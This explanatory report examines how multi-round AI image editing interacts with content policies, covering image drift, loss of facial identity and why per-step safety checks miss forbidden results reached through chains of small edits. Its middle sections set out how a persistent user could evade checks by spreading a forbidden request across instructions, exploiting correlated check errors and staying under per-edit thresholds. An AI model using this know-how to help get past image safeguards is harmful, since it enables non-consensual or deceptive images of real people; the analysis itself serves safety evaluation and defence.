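# Content policies in iterative AI image editing, where each output becomes the next input

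## What is iterative image editing, and what is a content policy meant to stop?

Iterative image editing means changing a picture with an AI model over several rounds, where each round after the first starts from the previous round's output. The user types an instruction such as "paint the walls green", looks at the result, and repeats until satisfied. Companies that run these editors publish content policies that forbid certain images and uses, such as sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them or faked pictures meant to sway an election. A service can approve every request in a series and still produce a final picture that its own policy forbids.

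### How an editor turns a picture and a sentence into a new picture

*Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the task as transforming an image according to a written instruction. The edit can be local (adding a lamp, removing a car, retouching a face, changing the words on a sign) or affect the whole picture (turning summer into winter, or a photograph into a watercolour).

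Many current editors are diffusion models, which make pictures by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, describe the design that two recent ones, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, have in common. An encoder first compresses the input picture into a grid of numbers, in which each cell stands for a small patch. The program then sets up a second grid of the same size and fills it with noise. This second grid will become the output. At each step a neural network takes in the instruction, the input grid and the noisy grid together, and computes the direction in which to push the noisy one. After a number of these steps the noise has turned into a picture, and a decoder converts the grid back into pixels. With Z for the new grid, S for the grid of the input picture and T for the instruction, the process follows the equation

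dZ/dt = v(T, Z, S, t)

where v is the network's output and t marks how far the process has run. Only Z changes. S and T stay fixed throughout, as reference material.

So the editor generates a complete new picture, using the old one as a reference, rather than altering one patch of it. The design doesn't mark which patches should change, and the process treats all of them as "equally mutable", as He and colleagues put it. If the user mentions only the sofa, the network still has to redraw the floor and ceiling. The redrawn parts usually come out close to the original, but not always. In one of He and colleagues' examples, Qwen-Image-Edit added a subject as asked but also beautified the face of the person in the picture. In another, it removed a subject as asked but also moved an elephant. Redrawing everything also wastes computing time. *RegionE* (2025) speeds up editors by predicting the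 unedited regions in one step instead of many.

Autoregressive models, the other main family in the survey by Zang and colleagues, build an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. They also generate the whole image anew. Some newer systems combine the two approaches.

Some methods use a mask, an outline of the area to edit, to keep the rest of a picture unchanged. In OpenAI's current models, however, a mask is only guidance, and OpenAI's *image generation* guide for developers warns that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. If part of a picture must stay identical down to the pixel, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises pasting the approved edit into the original file afterwards.

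### A room in four edits

When Google released a new image editor in its Gemini app, two of its product leads suggested that users try furnishing an empty room in steps (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025, *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*). In this harmless example, a user uploads a photograph of a bare living room. The first edit paints the walls green, the second puts a bookshelf against the left wall, the third adds a sofa, and the fourth places a coffee table in front of the sofa.

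This is an edit chain, a series of edits in which each output image is the input to the next edit. The photograph of the bare room is the source image, the image the chain started from. If x₀ is the source image, Tₖ the instruction at edit k, and E the editor, then

xₖ = E(xₖ₋₁, Tₖ), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

At the fourth edit, the model works from x₃, a picture it made itself, and a request for a coffee table. It has to rebuild walls that it painted three rounds ago and has already rebuilt twice. The source image doesn't have to be a photograph. In the chains that *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses to test the safety of image models, the model first generates a picture from text and then edits it three times.

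If the user makes all four edits in one conversation, the service supplies the earlier pictures itself. A developer using OpenAI's models can include the previous image in the conversation or pass the ID of the previous response. By default, the chat model decides whether to edit the existing picture or generate a new one. Google's *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images*, a page about its Gemini image model, describes the same arrangement and also uses the example of an empty room furnished one piece at a time. The conversation then contains the original photograph, the instructions and every picture in between.

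Now suppose the user saves x₂, the green room with the bookshelf, closes the app, and the next day uploads the file to a new conversation and asks for the sofa. The chain of edits is the same as before, and the pictures could be too, but the service now receives only a file and a sentence. The original photograph and the first two instructions are no longer part of the request. Unless the service matches the file against its records or reads a mark left inside it, x₂ looks like any other uploaded picture. OpenAI offers developers a separate route for single edits like this, in which a request consists of images, a prompt, some settings and, if the developer chooses, a scrambled identifier for the user. The user could also take the file to a different company's editor, which would have no records of the earlier rounds.

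Neither route is suspicious. Sharon and Brichtova encourage people to upload an edited picture back into Gemini to turn it into a video. *FreqEdit* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes professional photographers refining a portrait through dozens of successive adjustments, from exposure and skin tone to hair colour, accessories and a final filter. OpenAI recommends that developers pass the previous output as the next input, ask for one change, and repeat which details must stay the same. Careful users produce long runs of small edits, so a service can infer very little about a user's intent from the length of a run alone.

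### What the policies forbid

Three published policies give a fair idea of the rules: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which governs the chatbot Grok, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). All three cover text and other output as well as images, so they mix the rules relevant to image editing with rules on malware, gambling or medical advice. The table collects the relevant rules on four subjects.

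| Subject | OpenAI forbids | SpaceXSI forbids | Google forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Non-consensual intimate content | Undressing real people, altering their image into an intimate or sexual context, pornographic likenesses | Non-consensual intimate imagery, and sexually explicit content generally |
| Children | Child sexual abuse material and any sexualising of people under 18 | Sexualising or exploiting children | Content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation |
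| Deceptive political images | Election interference, political campaigning, deceit, impersonation | Deceptive impersonation, showing a person in a false light | Misleading claims about democratic processes, and impersonation, where the aim is to deceive |
| Violence | Terrorism and violence, and exposing minors to graphic violence | Promoting critical harm to human life | Violence and incitement to violence |

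The companies agree most closely on children. They differ on politics. OpenAI bans campaigning altogether, Google bans only misleading claims, and SpaceXSI has no rule that names elections, so a faked picture of a candidate would have to fall under impersonation, false light or a general ban on misleading others. The policies are vaguest on graphic violence. None of the three explicitly bans bloody pictures as such. However, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on one of its image models, lists "Violence / Gore" among the categories in which OpenAI tests its safeguards, along with sexual, hateful, extremist, self-harm and political images, so the public policy is evidently a summary of something more detailed.

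### Three kinds of rule

The rules differ in what a person would have to know to apply them. For edit chains, this difference matters more than the rules' subjects, and sorting the rules by subject hides it.

A final-image rule concerns only what the finished picture shows. The ban on child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, and OpenAI applies it "whether or not any portion is AI generated". The picture's origin and the number of edits don't matter. A ban on gore works the same way. Such pictures can still be hard to judge, for example when the rule depends on the age of a person who does not exist, but all the evidence is in the picture.

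A difference rule concerns how a picture departs from a real source. SpaceXSI forbids users to undress real people or to alter a real person's image to place them in an intimate or sexual context. Applying this rule depends on knowing whether the image was altered. A picture of an adult in underwear may be an advertisement the model posed for or an edited staff portrait, and the two can look equally ordinary. Rules against deception raise the same problem, since a picture of a politician between two police officers may record a real arrest or may be a fabrication in which someone added the officers. To apply a difference rule, a reviewer needs the source image as well as the result.

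Even that may not be enough, because several of these rules also depend on consent. OpenAI bars the use of a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable appearance, without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Comparing two pictures can reveal that somebody changed the second, but not whether the person shown agreed. That person does know, and Google lets people complain if another user has generated or altered their likeness in the Gemini app without their explicit consent. They can complain only after they find out that the picture exists.

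A purpose rule concerns what the user intends to do. Four of Google's five rules on misleading activity include the words "in order to deceive", and Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. A faked photograph of a flooded polling station might therefore be acceptable on a slide in a class about disinformation, but making the same image to keep voters at home would break the policy. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning goes further, since it can cover even an honest, flattering portrait of a candidate if the customer is a campaign. The instructions sometimes reveal the user's purpose, but often the only evidence is what the user does with the file after downloading it, which the service cannot see.

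The categories overlap. Google's rule on sexually explicit content gives the example of material created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification", which combines what a picture shows with why someone made it. A faked photograph of a candidate's arrest, posted the night before a vote, breaks both a difference rule and a purpose rule, though it shows nothing indecent or bloody.

In an edit chain, the three kinds of rule depend on different information. A reviewer can apply a final-image rule to x₄ without knowing anything about the earlier rounds. A difference rule compares x₄ with x₀, but the fourth edit starts from x₃, which may already contain most of the change. A purpose rule may depend on an instruction from an earlier conversation, or on something the user never typed.

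### Policy drift and image drift

Policy drift occurs when a chain of edits moves towards or into content that the policy forbids, even though each edit was approved. Lee and colleagues describe how a benign image can become harmful through a series of requests that each look innocuous. The term applies whether or not the user planned this from the start.

Image drift is unrequested change that builds up as a model repeatedly re-creates an image. In the green room, for example, the model redraws the floorboards at every edit, even when asked to change something else, and each new version becomes the reference for the next. Liao and colleagues list the typical damage as distorted subjects, oversharpened edges and the loss of fine texture such as skin pores. In the editors they examined, the damage became severe after about five edits. The problem is familiar enough to developers that OpenAI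 tells them to restate the important constraints "if the result drifts".

Image drift and policy drift can each occur without the other. A picture of a living room could go through thirty edits until the bookshelf blends into the wall, without violating any content policy. Two flawless edits, meanwhile, can put a real person into a scene that never happened. Fixing image drift may make policy drift more harmful, because a faked picture of a real person does damage only if the person is still recognisable. When OpenAI released an editor that kept more of the original's details from one version to the next, it also noted that the editor's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes.

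The two can still occur together in one chain. An unrequested change may affect something that a rule protects, such as the face that He and colleagues saw retouched when the user had asked for something else. Image drift then moves the picture further from its source without any instruction that a reviewer could object to.

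## What happens to an image when a model keeps editing its own output?

In most editors researchers have tested, image drift becomes visible within about ten rounds, even when nobody asks for a change. The signs include speckle, colour casts, lost texture and faces that gradually stop resembling the person in the source image.

### How a small error enters at every pass

Written as a recursion, an edit chain is

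x(t+1) = F(x(t), c(t))

Here x(t) is the image after t edits, c(t) is the next instruction, and F is everything the editor does between receiving one file and returning the next.

Suppose every instruction asks for no change at all. A perfect editor would return x(t) exactly. A real editor returns x(t) plus an error, e(t), so after n rounds the picture is

x(n) = x(0) + e(0) + e(1) + … + e(n−1).

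How fast this sum grows depends on how alike the errors are. Sixteen errors of equal size in unrelated directions largely cancel and add up to about four times a single error. If they all go in the same direction, for example by each adding a little green, they add up to sixteen times a single error. Earlier errors can also cause later ones, because once x(t) contains speckle, the editor has to reproduce it as part of the picture.

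Much of e(t) comes from the encoder and decoder, which in most diffusion editors together form a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder converts pixels to the compressed grid, which can't hold everything in the picture, so the decoder has to approximate fine detail such as fur or grass.

Almog, Shamir and Fried (2025), in *REED-VAE*, showed how much damage the conversion does by itself. They took the editing network out and passed a picture of a tiger through the encoder E and the decoder D again and again:

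x(t+1) = D(E(x(t)))

Significant artefacts built up in a picture of a tiger after only 5 to 10 passes, even though nobody edited it. The tiger's outlines turned blobby, its fur and the grass blurred, and the orange faded while blue gradually appeared. In another test, 20 passes removed fine detail and added repeating patterns that weren't in the original. Smoothing the picture after each pass removed some artefacts but left it blurred.

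An editor can avoid the repeated conversions by keeping the compressed grid throughout a session and decoding it only at the end. But Almog and colleagues point out that the user then can't retouch the picture in ordinary software between edits, or switch to a model with a different kind of grid. They instead retrained the decoder on its own output, starting with four consecutive passes and eventually using 20. The new decoder kept the tiger's shape, colours and surface detail, but it could not undo the loss from the first encoding, which they regard as unavoidable.

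The network between the encoder and the decoder also adds errors. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *I2E*, attribute them to attention, the mechanism that lets every patch of the picture influence every other patch, so that a change to the sofa has some effect on the ceiling. They conclude that editors of this kind can't, even in theory, make a local edit and leave the rest untouched. Their experimental evidence is limited to a four-round test in which colour saturation and pixel differences got steadily worse. The conclusion also doesn't apply when a user pastes the edited patch back into the original file.

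### A hundred copies of one picture

In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a complete commercial editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro. They took 13 starting images, including a skyscraper, a misty forest, a plate of potstickers and two anime drawings. In most runs they asked for an exact copy, then for a copy of the copy, and so on for 100 steps. They varied the wording, the resolution and other settings, and repeated each setting five times. The experiment produced 28,000 images and cost over $4,000.

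After about 5 to 10 steps, the damage was obvious, with noise across the pictures and a green tint on some. The first pass had already reduced image size. The model outputs only certain sizes, so at its default setting it cropped a still life of 5632 by 3072 pixels and returned it at 2816 by 1504, about a quarter of the original pixel count. In a grid of anime portraits, the eyes had gradients of red, orange, purple and blue. The model began to drop the orange and purple after the second step, and every gradient was gone within five steps.

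The editor also stopped following instructions. In one run, Tang and colleagues asked it to add one apple to a table at each step. After reaching seven apples, it added none for three steps, although its summary gave the new total as eight each time. At the next step, it added a whole row.

The obvious remedies failed. Asking the model to remove noise at every step preserved neither the quality nor the content of the image. Keeping all the edits in one conversation didn't help either, even though the model could then, in principle, have gone back to the source image and the clean early versions.

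Other editors had the same problem with different symptoms. Nano Banana 2 produced wrinkles along the contours of objects, FLUX.2 [dev] scattered dots over them, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects. Tang and colleagues doubt that watermarks are the only cause, because Google hides a watermark in the output of its models, such as Nano Banana 2, but FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen Image Edit are open models from other developers.

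*MTEdit* (2026), a more recent comparison of eight-edit chains on 5,000 cases, also shows a decline. All the editors began with image quality scores around 4.3. By the eighth edit, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had fallen to 3.83, Nano Banana 2 to 3.70 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite to 3.51.

A service that uses software to rate image quality could still miss this damage. Tang and colleagues tested 23 ratings that score a picture without comparing it to the original, and 21 of them gave some degraded copies a better score than the cleaner first copy. On BRISQUE, a widely used rating where lower is better, one clean image scored 34.1 and its twentieth copy, by then full of noise, scored −9.8. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers trained these ratings on artificial distortions that look unlike a model's noise. The two ratings that worked, RALI and VisualQuality-R1, are newer and use large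 vision-language models. Nano Banana Pro's own summaries were slow to mention noise in the input, first doing so at step 20 to 37 on average, depending on the picture.

*Banana100* used only AI-generated starting images, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left out photorealistic human faces because distorted faces disturb viewers. Both gaps matter for content policy. The paper provides strong evidence about images in general but almost none about what happens to a person's likeness.

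*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) similarly reports that automatic scores and human ratings disagreed. Five open models edited pictures for five rounds, each time with the same instruction to make the picture represent a particular subject in a particular country. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text, stayed flat or rose slightly, but reviewers from the country in question gave sharply lower marks for quality and cultural accuracy.

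### Drift that looks fine at every step

*Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of drift that is harder to notice than speckle or green tints. Each edit looked highly realistic, but regions that nobody had asked to change shifted towards the textures and styles that the generator tends to produce. The paper calls this prior-induced editing drift, where "prior" refers to the model's built-in expectations about what pictures look like. In one example, Nano Banana Pro altered details of a sofa cushion unrelated to the instruction.

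Ye and colleagues ran 96 sessions of three edits each and compared the unedited background before and after every edit. With several editors, the two versions became more alike as the session went on. The researchers suggest that each redraw brings the background closer to what the model would have painted anyway, so the next redraw changes less, even though the background is still moving away from the original.

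Suppose three edits shift the background by 10, 6 and 3 units in the same direction. Each shift is smaller than the last, but the background has still moved 19 units in total. The chain may be approaching a picture that F returns almost unchanged, though this is still a hypothesis, and three edits make a short chain.

Comparing each picture only with the one before it may give false reassurance. *IrisMix* (2026), a system for editing make-up, includes a better test, which measures how much the colour differs from both the previous round and the original image. The comparison with the original covers only the parts of the face that no round has edited, so any change there is unrequested.

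### How quickly a face changes

Rules about likeness protect people whom others can recognise, so the most important policy question is how long a face stays recognisable under repeated editing. Ren, Zhang and Xia measured this in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (September 2026). They used face-recognition software that turns a face into a list of numbers. For each person, they averaged the numbers from several photographs, then scored how closely the face in each edited picture matched that average, with 1 being a perfect match. The edits included turning the head, changing the background and lighting, adding sunglasses and zooming out.

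| Editor | Similarity at the initial step | Similarity after four edits | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 25% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 23% |
| GPT-Image-2 with Phota's identity layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 11% |
| Nano Banana 2 with Phota's identity layer | 0.77 | 0.67 | 13% |

The identity layer in the last two rows stores a profile of the person and supplies it at every edit. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells it, so the comparison between the rows deserves some caution. Some of the fall in the unaided editors' scores is not drift, because sunglasses hide part of a face and zooming out makes it smaller. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-Image-2 scored about 0.71 on larger faces and 0.56 on small ones. A score of 0.53 also does not mean that 53% of the likeness remains. Ren and colleagues set no single score at which a face stops counting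 as the same person, and they warn that the software may disagree with human perception.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) is a much larger test, with about a million images. It ran six editors on roughly a thousand celebrity photographs, making four edits in a row, and compared each result with other photographs of the same celebrity. Similarity averaged 22 to 33% below its starting value for most of the editors, and 84 to 89% below for Flux-Dev. The type of edit made a large difference. On one of the two photograph collections, similarity dropped 19% when Bagel-Edit changed hair and 53% when it changed the direction of the head or gaze.

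These percentages are averages over all four edits, so if the loss kept growing, the last picture was worse than the average. But Nair and colleagues chose starting photographs that already matched their reference photographs very closely, which probably makes the fall look steeper. They also found about 25 unrequested changes to things like hair, beards and glasses for every 100 instructions.

There is less evidence on longer chains of face edits. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows a ten-edit session in which a chef's appearance began to change at the first edit and the chef's identity had shifted substantially by the tenth. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a training method that reduces the problem.

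### Does drift have a direction that matters to policy?

Over repeated edits, a face can drift at random or in a consistent direction. Consistent drift is more worrying because an editor that tended to make people look younger or their clothes scantier could move the image towards a forbidden picture even if the user never requested one. No study appears to have tested for this by measuring skin tone, apparent age, body shape or sexualisation after each edit in a chain.

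The closest evidence on skin tone comes from single edits. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open editors on 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. The 20 editing instructions included showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none asked for a different skin tone. Two AI models judged the 5,040 results and found lighter skin in 62 to 71% of them, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75% for Black and Indian people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

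Human raters saw a smaller effect than the AI judges did. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, the raters averaged about 3.2 and the AI judges about 3.5 to 3.6 for the same pictures. But the raters confirmed that the effect differed by race. Seo and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of the editing models, not as an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

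If one edit lightens the skin a little, ten edits might lighten it a lot. The effect could also level off after a few rounds, because each later edit would start from a lighter face, and the editors lightened portraits of White people less often. Only a test on chains could settle this. A simple one would repeat a neutral instruction on a balanced set of portraits and measure skin tone after every round.

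Colour casts complicate the matter because a tint over the whole picture also changes the skin. Almog and colleagues saw a shift towards blue, while Tang and colleagues saw one towards green. In an example from *ACEdit* (2026), where a picture's background was changed three times in a row, one correction method carried over the colours of an earlier sunset. By the third edit, the whole image was purplish, a bear had turned reddish and a clock face pink. The tint therefore seems to depend on the editor, and sometimes on earlier images in the chain.

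Nair and colleagues have some evidence that the editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. That evidence does not show what the faces change into. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a face-recognition score does not measure body shape.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring drift in sexual content. One model criticised a picture and another corrected it, round after round, and several detectors of unsafe images scored the results. With Qwen-Image-Edit, the detectors disagreed. One score fell from 0.082 for the original pictures to 0.020, while another rose from 0.108 to 0.189 (lower is safer on both). Because the loop was meant to make the pictures more acceptable, neither score measures the effect of drift by itself. The disagreement does suggest that anyone measuring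 sexualisation over a chain of edits should use more than one detector.

### What happens when faces stop drifting

As a face drifts over repeated edits, someone who wants a better portrait may get a picture of a stranger. The same drift gives the victim of a faked scene some protection, though a caption can still name the victim. Drift also limits the number of useful edits. After ten rounds, speckle and ignored instructions make the picture useless to both photographers and forgers.

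Developers are working hard to remove this limit, for commercial reasons. The method in *MTEdit* kept quality scores between 4.27 and 4.30 through all eight edits. *ACEdit* reports a training method that reduced the drift in colour and detail over 15 consecutive edits. Ye and colleagues cut out the part that needs editing, change it, and blend it back into the original, so the background never goes through the model.

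OpenAI reports the same improvement in ChatGPT, a mass-market product. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the model released on 8 September makes people from reference photographs more recognisable and allows repeated edits "without degrading image quality over time". OpenAI published no measurements with these claims, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

If the claims hold, steadier models probably make policy drift more dangerous. A plan that needs twelve small edits only works if the victim's face is still recognizable after the twelfth. A steadier editor also leaves less of the speckle and smearing that might make a viewer suspicious. This is an inference, because no published test compares how far chains of edits get towards forbidden content in editors that preserve faces well and in editors that don't. OpenAI's safety report on the new model gives no results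 for chains of edits.

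## Why can every edit pass its check while the series breaks the policy?

The safety layers that image services describe publicly are mostly per-step checks, which judge one edit from its instruction, input image and output image. At the fourth edit of the living room, such a check would receive the request for a coffee table, the picture x₃ and the new picture x₄, and would approve or block the edit. Whether a user gains anything by working in small steps depends on how accurate the check is and which rule it enforces.

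### When small steps gain nothing

If a service checks every output against a final-image rule, such as a ban on gore, and never makes a mistake, an edit chain can't give the user a forbidden picture, however many edits it contains. The service checks the last picture in the chain, xₙ, exactly as it would check a picture from a single request, and the wording of the instructions doesn't affect that check.

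So small steps can get around the policy only if the check makes mistakes, the check judges the size of each change instead of the result, or the rule depends on something that xₙ doesn't contain.

### When the check makes mistakes

Automated checks tend to make most of their mistakes on borderline pictures. As a made-up example, suppose an output check catches 95% of plainly gory pictures but only 50% of those just over the line. A user who asks outright for a plainly gory picture gets it 5% of the time. A user whose series of edits ends just over the line succeeds 50% of the time, but gets a milder picture. If that user then edits the milder picture into a plainly gory one, the result has to pass the check too. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance of passing both times is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%, which is lower than the 5% chance from asking outright.

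But mistakes on neighbouring pictures are unlikely to be independent. The seventh and eighth pictures in a chain share most of their content, so whatever misled the check in x₇ is probably still present in x₈. In the extreme case, the check repeats its previous verdict whenever the change is small, so a single mistake near the line carries through the rest of the chain and the chance of success stays at 50%. The benefit of small steps therefore depends heavily on how often a check repeats its mistakes, which its accuracy on separate pictures doesn't measure.

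Chains have two other advantages for a persistent user. If the eighth edit is blocked, the user still has x₇ and loses only one round. The user can also spread the description of a forbidden picture over several instructions, whereas a single request would have to contain the whole description, which a check on the text could detect.

### Ten small changes to a face

A check can also work as designed and still fail to enforce the policy, because it measures only how much each edit changes the image. Imagine a portrait service that promises to keep its customers recognizable. It runs face-recognition software on the input and output of every edit, and blocks any edit that changes the face by more than 0.05 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. A customer makes ten edits that each change the face by 0.04, so they all pass. If the changes add up, the final face differs from the source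 image by 0.40, eight times the limit for a single edit.

If changes add up like distances in a straight line, a limit of L on each edit allows a total change of up to n × L after n edits. Most face-recognition software instead scores similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, one for each face. A fall from 1 to 0.96 corresponds to a turn of about 16 degrees. Ten such turns in unrelated directions reduce the similarity to about 0.96¹⁰, or 0.66. That is a fall of 0.34, close to the 0.40 that comes from adding the ten separate falls. Three turns in exactly the same direction also reduce the similarity by about 0.34, although their separate falls add up to only 0.12.

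The 0.04 in the example is close to the drift that real editors produce without a malicious user. In tests by Ren and colleagues, face similarity fell by an average of 0.045 per edit with GPT-Image-2. The tests measured similarity to reference photographs rather than to the previous picture, but a limit of 0.05 would probably still pass most ordinary drift.

To keep the total change below 0.10 over 30 edits, the service would need a stricter limit of about 0.003 per edit. That is less than a tenth of the average change in the GPT-Image-2 test, so the service would block almost every customer, including those who asked only for a new background. If the service has the source image x₀, it can avoid this trade-off by comparing each output with x₀, because the 0.10 limit then applies to the total change after any number of edits.

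### When the rule depends on the source image

Suppose an estate agency forbids advertisements that show furniture the room doesn't contain. One agent photographs a green, furnished living room and asks an editor to brighten the window. Another agent starts with a photograph of the bare room, adds green paint and furniture in one company's editor, then uploads the result to a second company's editor and asks it to brighten the window. Suppose also that the two files uploaded for brightening are identical, as are the two results.

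The second company's per-step check receives the same instruction, input and output for both agents, so it must return the same result for both. Approving the edit lets through a misleading advertisement, and blocking it stops an honest one. Formally, the check is a function c(Tₖ, xₖ₋₁, xₖ), while the rule is a condition on x₀ and xₖ. If two chains differ only in x₀, the check can't distinguish them, even when only one breaks the rule. A more capable model wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't receive x₀.

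This argument is weaker when a rule forbids a single, recognisable change and one service handles the whole chain, because a good per-step check can then enforce the rule. If the second agent had made all its edits through one service, a strict per-step check would have compared a room without a bookshelf to a room with one and blocked the first piece of furniture.

The argument still holds for edits made elsewhere, for changes too gradual for any one edit to break the rule, and for rules about combinations. An agency might allow its agents to brighten a room, remove clutter and widen the view slightly, but all three together could make a dark box room look like a suite. Rules about likeness often work the same way. OpenAI's rule doesn't forbid changing a background or a jacket, but several ordinary changes together can place a real person at an event they never attended.

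Purpose rules have the same weakness when an early instruction reveals the user's aim and a later one asks only for warmer light.

### How OpenAI checks an edit

OpenAI gives a fuller public account of its checks than Google or xAI does. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes three points at which software can stop a request. Before the request reaches the image model, safety classifiers check whether it breaks the policy, and OpenAI refuses it if they find that it does. If the request passes, a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, examines all the text and images going into the image generator and can block generation. The same model then examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

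For Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI describes the first layer as checks run by a language model. Another safeguard analyzes the input image and the instruction together and is meant to detect malicious edits. Some requests can be judged only by looking at both. "Make this part bigger" is unclear without the picture, and a photograph of a wound may be acceptable if the user wants to blur it but not to make it more gruesome.

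Joint analysis helps with final-image rules because it lets the monitor predict more accurately what the next picture will show. It helps less with difference rules, and neither of OpenAI's two cards describes comparing the output with the source image. The monitor could in principle use earlier pictures from the same conversation, but not if the user has continued the chain in a new conversation.

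Input blocking may also be weaker in a chain than it appears. When someone uploads a picture from elsewhere, the monitor checks it for the first time. In a chain that stays inside ChatGPT, the input to every edit after the first is the previous edit's output, which the same monitor has already passed. The monitor will probably pass it again unless the new instruction changes the result. This is an inference from OpenAI's description, and OpenAI has not published data that would test it.

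### What the layers catch and what they miss

OpenAI tested its checks on Images 2.0 by generating 3,112 images from prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each image ten times and labelled 685 (22.0%) as violating the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each layer of checks would have caught.

| Result for the 685 violating images | Number | Share |
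|---|---|---|
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 87.3% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 | 77.2% |
| Caught by the prompt layer but not the image layer | 60 | 8.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 | 96.1% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 3.9% |

If the two layers made mistakes independently, the share of images missed by both would be 12.7% × 22.8%, or 2.9%, which is about 20 images. The actual number was 27, so their mistakes appear to be correlated. The prompt layer missed 31% of the images that the image layer missed, but only 22% of the others.

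This evidence is modest, because with 685 images, independent layers would show a gap this large about one time in twenty. OpenAI's results for the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons and can search the web before drawing, show almost no overlap of this kind. In that mode, the image layer caught 76.9% of violating images and the prompt layer caught 47.8%. If their mistakes were independent, the two layers together would have caught 88.0%, and they actually caught 87.5%. However, the test can't detect violations that both layers and the grader miss, because those images were never counted.

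The thinking mode also shows why an overall safety rate can mislead. It produced far fewer violating images, 464 out of 6,944 attempts, because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. But the checks missed 12.5% of those images, about three times the rate in the ordinary mode. The overall share of safe outcomes was nearly the same in both modes, at 99.2% and 99.1%. Most of the protection in thinking mode comes from how the model responds to harmful requests, and the requests in an edit chain may not look harmful.

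The same concern applies to the ordinary mode. The prompts in OpenAI's test asked for forbidden pictures, which gave the prompt layer a good chance of catching them. Late in a chain, the user may ask only for softer light. If the prompt layer caught nothing and the image layer performed as before, the share of violating images missed would rise from 3.9% to 12.7%. This is a rough estimate, and it may be too low for difference rules, since the finished picture doesn't contain all the evidence.

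OpenAI reports outcomes for Images 2.5 per prompt. With the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 1.09% of adversarial prompts ended with an unsafe image shown to the user. On the same prompts, the figure was 1.41% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences was statistically significant.

The new figures also can't be compared with those in the earlier card. In April, 27 of 3,112 attempts with Images 2.0 (0.87%) ended in an undetected violation. In September, the rate for the same product was almost twice as high, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed.

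Results varied a lot by subject. For sexual content, the main model produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of prompts. The checks stopped nearly all the rest, and an unsafe image was shown for 0.52% of prompts. For political content, 90.4% of prompts led to a safe picture and 0.35% to an unsafe one being shown. The highest rate of unsafe images shown was 2.86%, for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Some samples were small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts, where one image counts for 2.56%.

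OpenAI gives no separate figure for fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, the subject that matters most for this topic. It puts them in an "other" category with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on images. Across that category, 1.64% of prompts ended with an unsafe image shown.

Neither card reports a test of edit chains. All the published rates are per prompt or per image, and a chain gives the checks many chances to fail. If each of twelve requests had an independent 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe image, the chance of at least one would be about 12%. Real chains differ from this calculation in both directions, because most of their instructions are milder than OpenAI's test prompts but their mistakes may repeat.

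### What Google and xAI publish

Google has tested repeated editing but published results only for quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) rates Nano Banana Pro using people's side-by-side comparisons of results from multi-turn sessions. The ratings work like those in chess, so a higher number means people preferred the model more often. Nano Banana Pro scored 1186, compared with 1045 for its predecessor and 1079 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1. The card has no equivalent score for how often such sessions ended in a forbidden picture.

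Two later model cards from Google DeepMind follow the same pattern. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers Nano Banana 2, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) both include multi-turn sessions in their quality tests. For safety, both describe automated and human evaluations during development, specialists who deliberately looked for weaknesses, assessors from outside the development team, and a review before release. They list "safety filtering" among the protections but don't explain how it works, and they give no rates.

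All three cards list six kinds of harmful content that Google aims to prevent, including hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit material. The list omits impersonation and deceptive pictures, although Google's public policy forbids both. Google introduces the list with "including", so its internal tests may cover more. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, with its own card from October 2026.

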